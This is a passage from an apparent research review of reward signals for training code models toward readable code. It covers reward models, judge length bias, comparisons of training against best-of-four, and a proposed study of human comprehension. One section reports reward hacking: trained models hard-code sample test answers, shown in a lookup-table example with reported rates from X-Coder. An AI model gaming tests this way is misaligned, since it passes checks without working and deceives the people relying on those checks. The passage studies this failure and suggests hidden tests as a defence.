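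A reward model can score qualities of code that no linter checks. *Themis* (2026) trains reward models for eight programming languages and five criteria, one of which is readability and maintainability. It measures their preference accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred version of a piece of code the higher score. Some of the preferences come from changes on GitHub, which show that one developer chose the new version but not that anyone else understands it faster.

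A reward model that predicts preferences accurately can still be a poor training target, because during reinforcement learning the model being trained writes thousands of solutions and moves toward whichever ones the reward model overrates. LLM judges change their scores after harmless edits, and Kadam warns about length in particular. In research on general chat models, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on human preferences. Kadam found no study of code that controls for this. Rewards from a judge could therefore lead to longer code, while rewards from analyzers alone push toward short or empty code.

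Adding a test reward doesn't rule out cheating either. Suppose the tests check a function only with the inputs 2 and 3:

```python
def square(n: int) -> int:
    """Return the square of n."""
    return {2: 4, 3: 9}[n]
```

The function passes both tests, states its types and has a docstring, but it fails for every other number. It could get full marks under any of the combined rewards above. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that an inspection by hand of 700 solutions from a model trained with test rewards found 60 (8.6%) that used such tricks, mostly storing the sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test. Hidden tests, which don't appear in the task description, are therefore a good defense against this trick, but only if their inputs vary enough that a model can't store the answers.

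### Training compared with best-of-four

Kadam, whose matched-budget experiment compared linter loops with fresh attempts, also tested all three training methods on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. The cleaned data contained only solutions that passed the tests with no analyzer findings. Each preference pair had two passing solutions, with the one with fewer findings labeled as preferred. The reinforcement learning reward combined passing the tests with having no findings.

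Each trained model then wrote four solutions per task, and the best-of-four filter chose one. The baseline is the untrained model, which also got four attempts. "New contests" are programming competitions held after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Training | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge (1–5) | HumanEval+ solved | New contests solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
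| 31B | none | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| 31B | cleaned data | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| 31B | preference pairs | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 85.5% | 28.0% |
| 31B | reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |
| 26B | none | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| 26B | cleaned data | 18.1 | 9.6 | 4.37 | 88.7% | 24.0% |
| 26B | preference pairs | 16.7 | 9.7 | 4.19 | 90.5% | 22.9% |
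| 26B | reinforcement learning | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 | 92.9% | 22.8% |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues by about a third on both models, more than the other methods. But the count again included reports from the analyzers that had supplied the training signal, and other measures changed little. No difference in complexity was large enough to rule out chance. The judge clearly preferred the 26B model's code after reinforcement learning and after training on cleaned data, but clearly disliked it after training on preference pairs. Human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.02 to 0.07 points higher than best-of-four, well within the margin of error.

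On HumanEval+, all three methods lowered the 31B model's correctness by 5.7 to 8.5 points and raised the 26B model's by 2.3 to 6.5 points. Neither model showed a clear change on the new contests, though the margin of error of about six points could hide a small loss. The models may have seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, and Kadam points out that the 31B model was already near the maximum score and had little room to improve.

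The linter loop left fewer issues than any of these methods, but it has to run on every task, while training happens once. Each of Kadam's training runs took from several hours to a few days. When Kadam compared ten published training techniques on the 31B model, seven beat a single attempt on their own goals, three beat best-of-two and none beat best-of-four. These techniques mostly use one call per task, so they can still save money for a team that generates a lot of code. The benefit would be fewer analyzer warnings, since this experiment gives no good reason to expect code that people find clearer.

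### Training on measured comprehension

No published study appears to have trained a code model on measured human comprehension. Masud and colleagues sort the rewards in their survey into test results, test coverage, similarity to a reference, search rankings and preferences. The 124 training studies Kadam covers used model judges, analyzers, tests, speed measurements and reward models. Of these, preferences come closest to measuring comprehension, but they depend on what people say about code, and people in Scalabrino's data were often wrong about whether they had understood a function.

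People can't score every program during training. A single pass over REAL's 2,038 training problems with eight solutions each would produce 16,304 programs. At five minutes per program, one reader would need about 1,360 hours. An experiment would therefore have to collect human results first and train a reward model to predict them:

1. Write several versions of a few thousand functions, all of which pass the same thorough tests. The versions should differ in ways that a coding agent's code really differs, such as names, helper functions, nesting and comments.
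2. Assign readers at random, so that each sees only one version of a function. Have them predict outputs, find planted bugs or make a small change, and record both correctness and time. Include experienced developers, since a student's difficulties may not be a reviewer's.
3. Train a reward model to predict which of two versions people handle better. Test it on new readers and new functions, and against line count alone.
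4. Train the code model with this reward, but count it only when the code passes hidden tests. Train one control model on tests alone and another on tests plus a linter.
5. Have new readers work through code from all three models on new tasks, without telling them which model wrote it. Include best-of-four from the untrained model.

The last step needs many readers. Suppose people answer 65% of questions correctly with the control model's code and 75% with the new model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 330 independent answers for each model, and more if each person answers several questions. Scalabrino's whole data set has fewer than 450 evaluations, spread over 50 functions.

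One round of reader testing probably wouldn't be enough. The trained model will write code unlike anything the first readers saw, and some of it will score well only because the reward model wasn't trained on data about how people read such code. The researchers would have to test a sample of the new code with readers, add the results to the data and retrain the reward model, then check whether the gap between predicted and measured comprehension shrinks.
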